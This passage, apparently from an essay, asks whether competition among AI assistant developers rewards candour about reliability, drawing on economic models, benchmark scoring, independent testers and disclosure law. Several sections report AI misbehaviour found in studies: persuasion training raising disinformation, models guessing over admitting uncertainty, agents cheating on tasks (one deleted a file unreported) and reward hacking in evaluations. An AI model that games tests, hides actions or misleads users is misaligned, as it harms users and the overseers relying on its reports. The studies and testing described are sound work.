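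El and Zou's headline figures suggest a worse trade-off than their table does. They report that a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. That result comes from the table's fifth row, where the disinformation rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the last row, disinformation fell by more than a quarter. They also pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from rejection fine-tuning and the rise from text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning increased Llama's misrepresentation by only 5.7%. For elections, they pair one model's 4.9% gain in votes with the other model's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

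El and Zou compare models before and after training to win, but never one seller with two, although they describe their results as a consequence of market competition. A lone seller also wants people to buy, and could train its model on the same kind of feedback. The experiment is good evidence that training a model to persuade can make it less truthful, but it does not test whether a second seller would make this worse.

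### Users who misread the evidence

The participants who got no feedback had very little evidence for judging an assistant. Economists have modeled markets where customers draw conclusions from too little evidence, and in some of these models competition makes customers worse off.

Ran Spiegler's *The Market for Quacks* (2006) describes healers whose treatments work no better than doing nothing. Each patient hears one story about each healer and one about someone who did nothing, and takes every story as typical. The healers choose only their prices. They can make money because some patients happen to hear about someone who recovered after treatment and someone who did nothing and didn't recover.

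Suppose 20% of people recover whatever they do, and recovery is worth $100. A lone quack charges the full $100. He sells to a patient who has heard a success story about him and a failure story about doing nothing, which happens 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the time. Patients therefore lose $16 on average, since the treatment does nothing for them. With *n* quacks, each can still charge $100 and sell to the patients who have heard a success story about him and about nobody else. In equilibrium he earns exactly what this would bring him, so the average patient loses

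$100 × *n* × 0.2 × 0.8^*n*.

| Number of quacks | Average loss per patient |
|---|---|
| 1 | $16.00 |
| 2 | $25.60 |
| 3 | $30.70 |
| 4 or 5 | $32.80 |
| 10 | $21.50 |
| 13 | $14.30 |

Adding a second quack makes patients worse off because they have another chance to hear a misleading success story. This happens even if no quack hides or exaggerates anything. Further quacks also push prices down, since more patients hear several success stories and choose the cheapest quack, but there must be thirteen quacks before patients lose less than they would to a single one.

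Competition between free assistants cannot lower prices, but it can make a user more likely to switch to an assistant that does worse than she does alone. Suppose she gets her task right 50% of the time on her own and 20% of the time with any of several assistants. She tries each method once, and switches to an assistant only if it succeeded and she failed. By this unpublished calculation, she switches 10% of the time if there is one assistant, 18% if there are two and nearly 50% if there are very many. Switching is a mistake here because every assistant is worse than she is. If they were all better, more assistants would help her, because she would be more likely to find one that she ought to use.

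Spiegler's *Competition over Agents with Boundedly Rational Expectations*, from the same year, comes closer to the question of candour. In its model, firms set many separate prices, and each customer checks one at random from each firm and buys from whichever looks cheapest. When more rivals enter, firms spread their prices out more, with a few very low ones to attract customers and higher ones elsewhere. They don't become cheaper overall, so customers gain nothing and may lose. Users who judge each assistant by one impressive answer give developers a similar reason to make their assistants very good at a few things and neglect the rest. Developers who can't predict what users will try, and whose users come back every day, have less to gain from this than a firm that sells to each customer once.

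Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), explain why a competitor might not gain by exposing a hidden cost. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month to provide and carries a hidden charge of $12, which informed users can avoid with effort worth $5 to them. Half of all users don't know about the charge, so firms collect an average of $6 per user from it, and fierce competition lowers the advertised price to $14. Uninformed users pay $26. Informed users pay $14 and spend $5 worth of effort, for a total of $19, which is less than the $20 the subscription costs to provide.

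A candid rival could advertise a subscription with no hidden charge, but it would have to ask $20 to cover its costs. A user who learns about the charge from the advertisement can pay $19 in total by staying with the firm that hides it and avoiding the charge herself, so the candid firm gains nothing by informing her. Gabaix and Laibson show that firms can go on hiding the charge however competitive the market is. Adding competitors lowers the advertised price, so it doesn't harm users overall, but it doesn't lead firms to disclose the charge.

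This mechanism works only if the hidden attribute earns the firm money it can use to cut its advertised price. An assistant that misses a clause in a contract may cost the user a lot of money, but the mistake earns its developer nothing. The closest parallel is an assistant that charges by the amount of work it does, because the user also pays for failed attempts that she has to repeat, a charge she didn't expect when she compared prices.

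## Results in which competing assistants serve the user

In most of the models so far, developers cared about little except getting users to adopt their assistants. Developers may also care what users do with the advice. Collina and colleagues prove that when they do, competition can serve a user almost as well as an assistant that shares her aims exactly, even if no developer shares them.

### Medical assistants from rival drug makers

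In one example, a doctor consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get better, other things being equal, but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug.

An example, with numbers that are not from the paper, shows why rivalry helps. Suppose drug A is right for 60% of patients and drug B is right for the other 40%. Each company gains 1 when a patient gets the right drug and 2 when the doctor prescribes the company's own drug.

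With only one assistant, the doctor would be right 60% of the time, whichever company provided it. Company A's assistant would stay silent, and the doctor would prescribe drug A to everyone. Company B's assistant would recommend drug B to everyone who needs it and to two thirds of those who don't.

Now suppose both companies offer assistants.

| | Doctor is right | Company A's payoff | Company B's payoff |
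|---|---|---|---|
| Both assistants silent | 60% | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Either one tells her everything | 100% | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Company B gains from candour, so the two companies won't both stay silent. The same reasoning rules out any other outcome in which the doctor makes mistakes. A sale for one company is a lost sale for the other, so the total of their sales bonuses never changes. If the doctor learned everything, the two companies together would gain twice what her patients gain. At least one company would therefore benefit from telling her everything.

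Collina and colleagues generalise this. In their game, the developers simultaneously commit to rules for how their assistants converse. The user knows the rules, talks to all the assistants and then acts. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and depend on her action and the facts. The theorems require that, for some set of non-negative weights, the weighted sum of the developers' payoffs, plus a constant, stays within a margin ε of the user's payoff, whatever she does and whatever the facts are. Her payoff then lies approximately in the *convex hull* of theirs, the set of all their weighted averages. In the drug example, a simple average works with ε equal to zero.

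The first theorem applies if an assistant with exactly the user's aims could lead her to her best action. In every equilibrium, her payoff is then at most 2ε below what she would get with that assistant. The bound is 2ε rather than ε because the weighted sum may be too high at the equilibrium and too low after a developer switches to full candour.

This result requires the developers to respond to each other. In a counterexample from the paper, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer each ignore the other. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor says nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer's report gets half of the guilty acquitted along with all of the innocent. The judge is right two thirds of the time, no more often than if she convicted everyone. The two lawyers' payoffs add up exactly to hers, so she would always be right if they took each other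 into account.

### Less demanding versions

The second theorem allows for a user who doesn't reason perfectly. She reports her current estimates honestly in each round of conversation and chooses better actions more often than worse ones. She still does nearly as well as she would with everyone's information, if her information and the assistants' largely overlap. But the guarantee is very loose. By the paper's formulas, ensuring that her estimates are within 0.1 of the truth would take at least six trillion rounds of conversation.

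The third theorem is easier to apply. The user first evaluates all the assistants and then uses only the one that serves her best, as a company might before signing a contract. She again gets within 2ε of what an ideal assistant would give her, and this guarantee doesn't depend on how much a conversation can convey.

Collina and colleagues simulated this third game using three payoff tables and up to six assistants. Each assistant began with the advice it would give as a monopolist. The others then took turns making offers that both they and the user preferred to the current one. The researchers also searched for the equilibrium worst for the user. Her payoff never fell below the guaranteed level and was usually above it. Competition reliably helped when the condition approximately held, but Collina and colleagues add in a later abstract that it did not always help when the condition failed.

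One of their invented tables shows that users can do well even without the condition. The user faces one of three situations, which we can take to be equally likely. The right action is worth 0.92 to her, a safe action is worth 0.78 in every situation, and a wrong one is worth 0.10. In each situation, one of the first three assistants agrees with her about the best action, and the other two would rather she did something else. The first assistant alone would leave her with about 0.83. With all three, she gets the full 0.92, because whenever she would miss the right action, the assistant that agrees with her can win her over by revealing it. Yet no weighted sum of the three assistants' payoffs ranks the right action above the safe one in every situation. (These figures are unpublished calculations from the table.)

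The user had much less to lose in the simulation based on real film ratings, where each assistant represented the fans of one genre. According to the table, a user who always followed a single group's favourites would lose less than 0.01, so competition could add almost no benefit.

Collina and colleagues tested whether real assistants meet the condition by asking a language model to rate films under 100 differently worded prompts and comparing its ratings with average human ratings. The best weighted combination of the 100 sets of ratings had about 75% less squared error than the best single set. Combinations of models also matched individual people's answers to opinion polls better than any one model did. But these tests use a model's answers to represent its developer's interests, and a model that rates films as people do may still belong to a company that profits when people choose badly.

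The condition could also hold by chance. If every developer aims at the user's interests and makes independent, random errors, the errors average out. By the paper's formula, with only two actions and two possible states of the world, 254 assistants are enough to be 95% sure of an ε of 0.1. Fewer might be enough, but users choose among far fewer than 254, and developers that train on similar material probably make similar errors rather than independent ones.

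### Listening to only one adviser

Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, reach a similar conclusion from a different assumption. Their receiver sees how each sender has committed to report, then chooses only one to hear from. If no sender can rule out that another shares the receiver's aims, two senders are enough for the receiver to learn everything relevant in every equilibrium.

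In their example, a policy is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and a policymaker can consult two experts. Each expert is probably biased, meaning he wants the policy implemented either way, but there is a small chance that he wants what the policymaker wants. When that chance is 10%, the results are as follows.

| | Policymaker decides correctly |
|---|---|
| One expert | 55% |
| Two experts, hears both (one equilibrium) | 59.5% |
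| Two experts, hears only the one she picks | 100% |

If the policymaker has picked an expert who is withholding information, the other expert can offer the same report with slightly more information, which he reveals only when he would want her to act on it. She and the second expert both prefer this offer, so she switches. The experts keep offering to reveal more until neither is withholding anything. If she listens to both experts instead of picking one, revealing more no longer wins an expert any influence, and both can go on misleading her.

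Any chance above zero is enough. If both experts are certain to be biased, they can both recommend the policy every time, and the policymaker is right half the time. Because the result changes so abruptly at zero, it depends heavily on experts noticing and exploiting very small advantages, and the laboratory senders described earlier often missed much larger ones.

### Many users with different aims

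A developer may want one user to be well informed and another to remain uninformed. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the outcome then depends on whether the developer can treat the two users differently.

With personalisation, a developer commits to a separate conversation rule for each user. Each developer's payoff must now split into parts that each depend on one user's action, and for each user, some weighted sum of the developers' parts that concern her must approximate her own payoff. When both conditions hold, every user does nearly as well as she would with an ideal assistant that had only the information all the developers share. If she did worse, some developer could gain by offering her a better rule without changing anything for anyone else.

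Without personalisation, competition can fail completely to serve users. In a version of the paper's counterexample, two users each have to pick the right one of 20 equally likely answers, which is worth 1, or do nothing, which is worth 0.1. Developer 1 gains 1/3 if the first user is right and 2/3 if the second does nothing. Developer 2 has the same gains with the users swapped. Any information reaches both users, so disclosure would earn each developer only 1/3, while silence earns it 2/3. Both developers stay silent, and each user gets 0.1 instead of 1. If the developers could personalise, each would inform the user it wants informed, and both users would get 1.

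Competition leaves users no better or worse off in this example, since a single developer would also have stayed silent. Full disclosure by both developers is also an equilibrium, as in the earlier models where each sender can reveal everything.

The guarantee holds again without personalisation if each developer's payoff is a weighted sum of the users' payoffs and the developer can reveal all it knows. But the permitted shortfall grows as the weight on a user shrinks. When Collina and colleagues fitted language models to polling data on American political groups, the lowest weight on any group was only about one seventh, even for the best single model. With that weight, an ε of 0.1 would allow a shortfall of 1.4, which is more than the full 0-to-1 scale. Adding one or two more models greatly improved coverage of the groups.

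Published test results reach everyone, so they resemble the case without personalisation. The confidence an assistant expresses in conversation is closer to the personalised case, at least if the assistant remembers its users.

### Developers who want only to be chosen

Unlike the drug companies in the doctor's example, which have some stake in patients' recovery, a developer that cares only about market share has no stake in its users' success. El and Zou's training likewise rewarded their models only for winning over the audience. Collina and colleagues say they do not assume AI agents want to be "chosen", and in their game a developer the user doesn't choose still gains or loses from what she does. They don't test whether their condition holds for developers motivated by market share. The derivation below is unpublished.

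Suppose each developer gets 1 if the user adopts its assistant and 0 if she doesn't. Consider what happens when she adopts assistant 1. If it is reliable she gets 1, and if it is unreliable she gets 0. The developers' payoffs are the same in both cases, because they depend only on her choice. Any weighted sum of them, plus a constant, is therefore the same number *s* in both cases. The condition requires

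|*s* − 1| ≤ ε and |*s* − 0| ≤ ε,

which is possible only if ε is at least one half. The guarantee then allows a shortfall of 2ε, or at least 1, which is the entire range of her payoffs. The theorem therefore guarantees her nothing. Adding developers doesn't help if they all have the same motive.

A weaker version of the condition doesn't help either. Collina and colleagues note that their proof needs the condition to hold only on average, and only for the equilibrium and the outcome under an ideal assistant. In the earlier game with two assistants, captive users average 0.20 when both developers are silent and 0.36 when both disclose. If all users are captive, each developer has half the market either way, so ε is at least 0.08. The theorem can then guarantee at most 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20, which is what users get when both developers are silent.

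Gradwohl and colleagues' result also does not cover developers that want only market share. It requires some chance that each developer would want the user to pick a rival when the rival is better for her, and these developers never want that.

Their senders also know what is best for the receiver, whereas an assistant that has information only about its own reliability can't tell a user whether another would serve her better. The guarantee in the personalisation paper has the same limitation, since it counts only information that all the developers share. If two assistants fail independently and each developer knows only about its own, the developers share no relevant information. The user is then guaranteed only what she would get with no information, even if both developers wanted the best for her. Developers that test each other's assistants would not have this problem.

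### Renewals and reputation

Developers do have some reason to care about users' success, because satisfied users renew and recommend the product. Suppose a developer earns 1 when a user adopts its assistant and a further *r* if the assistant serves her well. If she always adopts one assistant or another, the developers' payoffs add up to

1 + *r* × (her payoff).

Dividing by *r* gives the user's payoff plus a constant, so the condition holds exactly, however small *r* is. If every developer can also report on every assistant, the theorem guarantees her the full benefit of disclosure even when the interest in renewals is slight.

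If developers can report only on themselves, *r* has to be larger. In the earlier two-assistant market, where half the users are captive, the developers no longer both stay silent once *r* exceeds one third. Once it exceeds 0.6, each developer does better by disclosing, regardless of what its rival does. A user who pays for one more year if the assistant served her well, and leaves if it didn't, corresponds to an *r* of 1, which is well above both thresholds.

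But users renew if they think the assistant served them well. Someone who misses a failure renews anyway, which reduces the reward for candour. With an *r* of 1, mutual silence ends only if users notice more than half of all failures, and disclosure becomes each developer's best choice whatever its rival does only if users notice more than three quarters. Programmers might notice that many, but the woman with the contracts probably wouldn't. If people also return to assistants that flatter them, as the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment said they would, some renewals reward flattery instead of good service.

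Renewals also don't restore the condition for users who might be better off with no assistant. Suppose a user's outside option is worth 0.5 to her and nothing to the developers. If she adopts an unreliable assistant instead, she gets nothing and a developer gets 1. She does better with the outside option, but no weighted sum of the developers' payoffs can be higher there, so ε is at least 0.25 whatever *r* is. The choosy users, the only ones whom competition harmed in the two-assistant market, get 0.68 there under full disclosure. The theorem can therefore guarantee them at most 0.18, well below their outside option. The drug example avoids this problem by assuming that every patient needs one of the two drugs. If a patient needed neither, each company would still gain if the doctor prescribed its drug.

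### Choosing after a trial

A developer that only wants users to choose its assistant can still have a strong reason to make it candid if users judge each assistant by how useful it is over many tasks. An assistant that says which of its answers are doubtful is then more valuable than an equally able one that doesn't.

In the earlier example, a user could check a $100 contract herself or pay an assistant $10 to do it. If the assistant tells her truthfully which contracts are easy for it, she delegates those, does the rest herself, and keeps an average of $52 per contract. If it always claims high confidence, she does better checking them all herself and keeps $40. If two assistants are available and only one is candid, she picks that one, and the other's developer has to match its candor or lose her. This holds even if no developer cares about her success, so it doesn't depend on Collina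 and colleagues' condition.

For competition to serve the user, she has to find out how often each assistant's confident answers are wrong before she commits to one. A law firm could do this by giving each assistant a few hundred contracts that its lawyers had already checked. An individual subscriber rarely has a set of checked answers to compare, and without one, an assistant that bluffs looks more capable than a candid one.

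## Reports by independent testers and disclosure required by law

A tester with a set of checked answers could compare the assistants once and publish the results. It can report on every assistant and has no captive users to lose. In the two-assistant market where competition did harm, a tester that showed each user which assistants were reliable for her would raise average welfare from 0.35 to 0.52, the same level as if one company owned both assistants.

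The tester wouldn't have to reach everybody. Suppose it informs a share *s* of users, and the developers stay silent towards the rest as before. Average welfare is then

0.35 + 0.17*s*,

which exceeds the single-assistant figure of 0.40 once *s* is above 0.29. (This is an unpublished calculation.) A user counts as informed only if the tester covers her kind of task and she looks up the result. A tester that covered half of all tasks and reached half of all users would fall just short.

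An overall reliability score wouldn't help users in this market. Each assistant is reliable for 20% of users, and a tester that confirmed this would only be telling them what they already know.

### What developers publish themselves

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored AI companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose, from training data to the effects of their models after release.

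| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The results before and after the drop in 2025 are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But several companies that appeared in both editions also scored lower: OpenAI by 14 points, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. In some cases, a company had stopped disclosing some information it had previously disclosed.

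A company can get a high score without telling users how often its assistant is wrong. Companies tend to publish test results, but Wan and colleagues found that the companies often explain their methods too briefly for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions will probably do better on the test than on a new contract.

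The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. This fits the earlier models, in which choosy customers make candour profitable, though three companies are not much evidence. In the researchers' view, the large developers in the middle of the index seem to want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

With each major model, developers also publish a *system card*, which describes the tests they ran before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities, on the model's ability to improve AI systems, and on safeguards. These sections don't help a user decide whether to rely on an answer about a contract. Some cards do contain error rates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* repeats these figures from the GPT-5 system card for SimpleQA, a test of short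 factual questions.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |

Anyone who ranked the two models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

### Tests that make guessing pay

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of scoring is one reason models keep guessing instead of admitting uncertainty. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, anything else earns 0, and a model gives its best answer a probability *p* of being right. Answering then earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is the better strategy however small *p* is. The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit,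 but possibly less than it gave some wrong answers.

Developers choose between versions of a model partly by these scores, so a technique that makes a model more honest can make it look worse. A separate test of honesty does little to change this if the well-known rankings still reward guessing.

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, the average score from answering is

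*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. A penalty of 1 point makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. With a penalty of 1, the smaller GPT-5 model in the table would score −4 and o4-mini −51, which reverses their order.

The right penalty depends on the user. The woman who should delegate a contract when the chance of success is at least 0.5 would want a penalty of 1, while someone with more at stake, whose threshold is 0.8, would want a penalty of 4. A single penalised score therefore can't rank the assistants correctly for both.

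Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust to it as students do in an exam. They call this an *open rubric*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested it in the journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), on four models from late 2025, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They also tested a precaution in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the precaution reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy scores would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the precaution improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

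Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question. Newer models may do better, but telling these models the penalty was not enough to stop them from being overconfident.

Penalties should work better in a benchmark than in the auction-like contests described earlier, where an assistant could win a task by claiming slightly more confidence than its rival. A benchmark ranks models by how their answers turned out over thousands of questions, so a guess below the confidence threshold lowers a model's expected score and, usually, its rank. But an open rubric doesn't test how a model behaves when nobody mentions a penalty. A developer could train a model to answer cautiously when the prompt mentions one and to guess confidently the rest of the time.

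Some current tests do penalise errors. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining. The website Live in the Future reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet in April 2026, at 57%, but gave wrong answers to nearly nine in ten of the remaining questions. That works out to a net score of about 20. A model that answered half the questions correctly and declined the rest would have scored 50.

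### Testers that compare everyone

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of AI models on 17 benchmarks, in December 2026. The company says it runs each new release on the benchmarks and publishes every result. It keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

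The test had only 25 scenarios, so I would ignore the difference between Astra's 0.8% and the 1.1% for its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol. The difference between 1% and 60% is large enough to matter, and a company that lets agents work unattended should want to know about it. No developer would have volunteered the 62.8%. But an agent that never cheats can still make honest errors, such as misreading a clause.

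A user choosing an assistant needs results from her own field. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law. Astra came first overall, yet they call it bad at software engineering, so a programmer who followed the overall ranking might choose badly. But results for a single field are rough because they rest on few tasks. If the tasks were divided evenly among the fields, law would have about 19. If each were graded pass or fail, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of more than 20 points either way.

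General rankings can also hide how far every model falls short of what a user needs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of them met the group's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capabilities.

Testers make mistakes too, and models can mislead them. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a test may appear to have an ability it lacks. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both miss such cheating. Efroni therefore plants known loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when a model uses one.

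Users also inform each other. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier rated about a fifth of them significant or severe. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more selective, with 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Neither collection can be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how often the agents did the same work without trouble. A popular assistant will also attract more complaints than an obscure one with the same faults.

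### When testers compete for business

Credit rating agencies were supposed to solve the same problem. A company that issues bonds knows more than investors do about whether it will repay them, and an agency that rates many companies can inform all investors. But the company usually pays for the rating, which gives the agency a reason to rate it favorably.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models a market in which a rating agency is paid only if the issuer buys and publishes its rating, and some investors take published ratings at face value. Agencies are tempted to inflate ratings to win business, especially when many investors are trusting. More agencies also give the issuer more chances to find a favourable rating and leave the others unpublished, which is called *ratings shopping*. Competition among agencies can therefore make the market less efficient.

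Shopping among testers for a favorable verdict can harm users even if every tester is honest. Suppose, using numbers that are not from the paper, that half of all assistants are good and half are bad. A user gains 1 from using a good assistant and loses 2 from using a bad one, so she should adopt an assistant only if the chance that it is good exceeds two thirds. Each tester reaches the right verdict 80% of the time, independently of the others, and the developer decides which verdicts to publish.

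With one tester, 80% of good assistants and 20% of bad ones get a pass. With two, 96% of good assistants and 36% of bad ones get at least one pass. A trusting user adopts an assistant whenever she sees a pass. A sceptical user knows how many testers there are and assumes that a missing verdict was a fail.

| | Trusting user | Sceptical user |
|---|---|---|
| One tester | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Two testers, developer publishes what it likes | 0.12 | 0.28 |
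| Two testers, all verdicts public | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The second tester helps the sceptical user and harms the trusting one, but it helps both if all verdicts are public. In an earlier version of their paper, Bolton and colleagues similarly recommended that issuers pay agencies before seeing the ratings and that every rating be published.

In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the growth of Fitch, the third large rating agency, in a market that Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) had long dominated. They compared industries and years in which Fitch had a larger or smaller share of the ratings, from the mid-1990s to 2006. Where Fitch's share was larger, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings tracked bond yields less closely and were worse at predicting which companies would default.

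That isn't conclusive, because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in other ways. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang re-examined the data in 2015 and attributed the link between Fitch's share and higher ratings to such differences. In other cases, stricter or more informative ratings followed the entry of a new agency. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips found in 2012 that when S&P entered the market for insurer ratings, which A.M. Best had dominated, it set higher standards than A.M. Best for a similar rating. Han Xia found in 2014 that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, started to cover the same company.

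Xia's result suggests that it matters a lot who pays the new tester. AI testers have one advantage over rating agencies, because anyone can buy access to a released assistant and test it without the developer's consent. If the tester also publishes everything, as Gray Swan says it does, the developer can't suppress a bad result. The developer can still leave the result out of its own announcements, and readers who see only those are in the position of the trusting user.

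Before a model's release, the developer decides who can test it and on what terms. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to such tests will create meaningful oversight. Money could also influence testers. Transluce, a non-profit tester, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees, but none from the companies themselves. It had carried out no paid evaluations and promises to disclose any it does. The policy follows an AI Evaluator Forum standard that requires testers to publish their rules on conflicts of interest. Gray Swan's position is different because its tracker includes results for a model that carries the name of Gray Swan's own Cygnet.

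### What the law makes developers disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of *frontier models*, models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When these developers release a new model, they must publish a short report that gives its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. They must also tell people how to contact them.

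Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. In their report on each new model, they must summarise their assessments of those risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

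SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports go to officials, not the public. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm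 Morrison Foerster.

An error such as missing a clause in a contract falls far below all of these thresholds. The only part of SB 53 that bears on everyday use is the requirement to list intended uses and restrictions, which a developer can meet without publishing any error rates. The penalties for hiding incidents can encourage candour, but only about the incidents the laws cover.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to what a user needs. Article 15 requires the instructions for use of a high-risk AI system to state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. A general assistant that someone uses to check her own contracts would probably not count as high-risk.

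### False claims and comparisons with rivals

Everyday reliability falls mainly under consumer protection law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims, and it expects companies to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before making it. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent tests had found the detector right only 53% of the time on general text. The FTC also alleged that DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether the product's output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

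These rules penalize specific false claims, as in the earlier models of costly lying. But they also give a developer a reason to avoid specific claims, because it needs evidence to advertise "right on 95% of contracts" and hardly any to advertise "our most capable model yet." A company may also break the law by leaving out a fact whose omission makes its other statements misleading, but it has no general duty to publish its error rates. It is unclear how the rules would apply when an assistant tells one user, in one conversation, that it is 90% sure.

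The FTC has encouraged advertisers since 1979 to name their competitors in truthful comparisons. EU law allows comparative advertising if it isn't misleading and objectively compares relevant, verifiable features. A developer may therefore publish a rival's failure rate on contracts, which is what ended the silence in the two-assistant game.

A developer that publishes a test of a competitor's assistant takes a legal risk. Under the US Lanham Act, a company can sue a competitor for false or misleading advertising about either company's products, and a developer whose test was small or badly designed might lose. Two competing developers would both stay silent only if each expected testing and possible lawsuits to cost more than it would earn from the users it gained by publishing first. That is more likely for a narrow kind of legal work than for a task that millions of people give their assistants.
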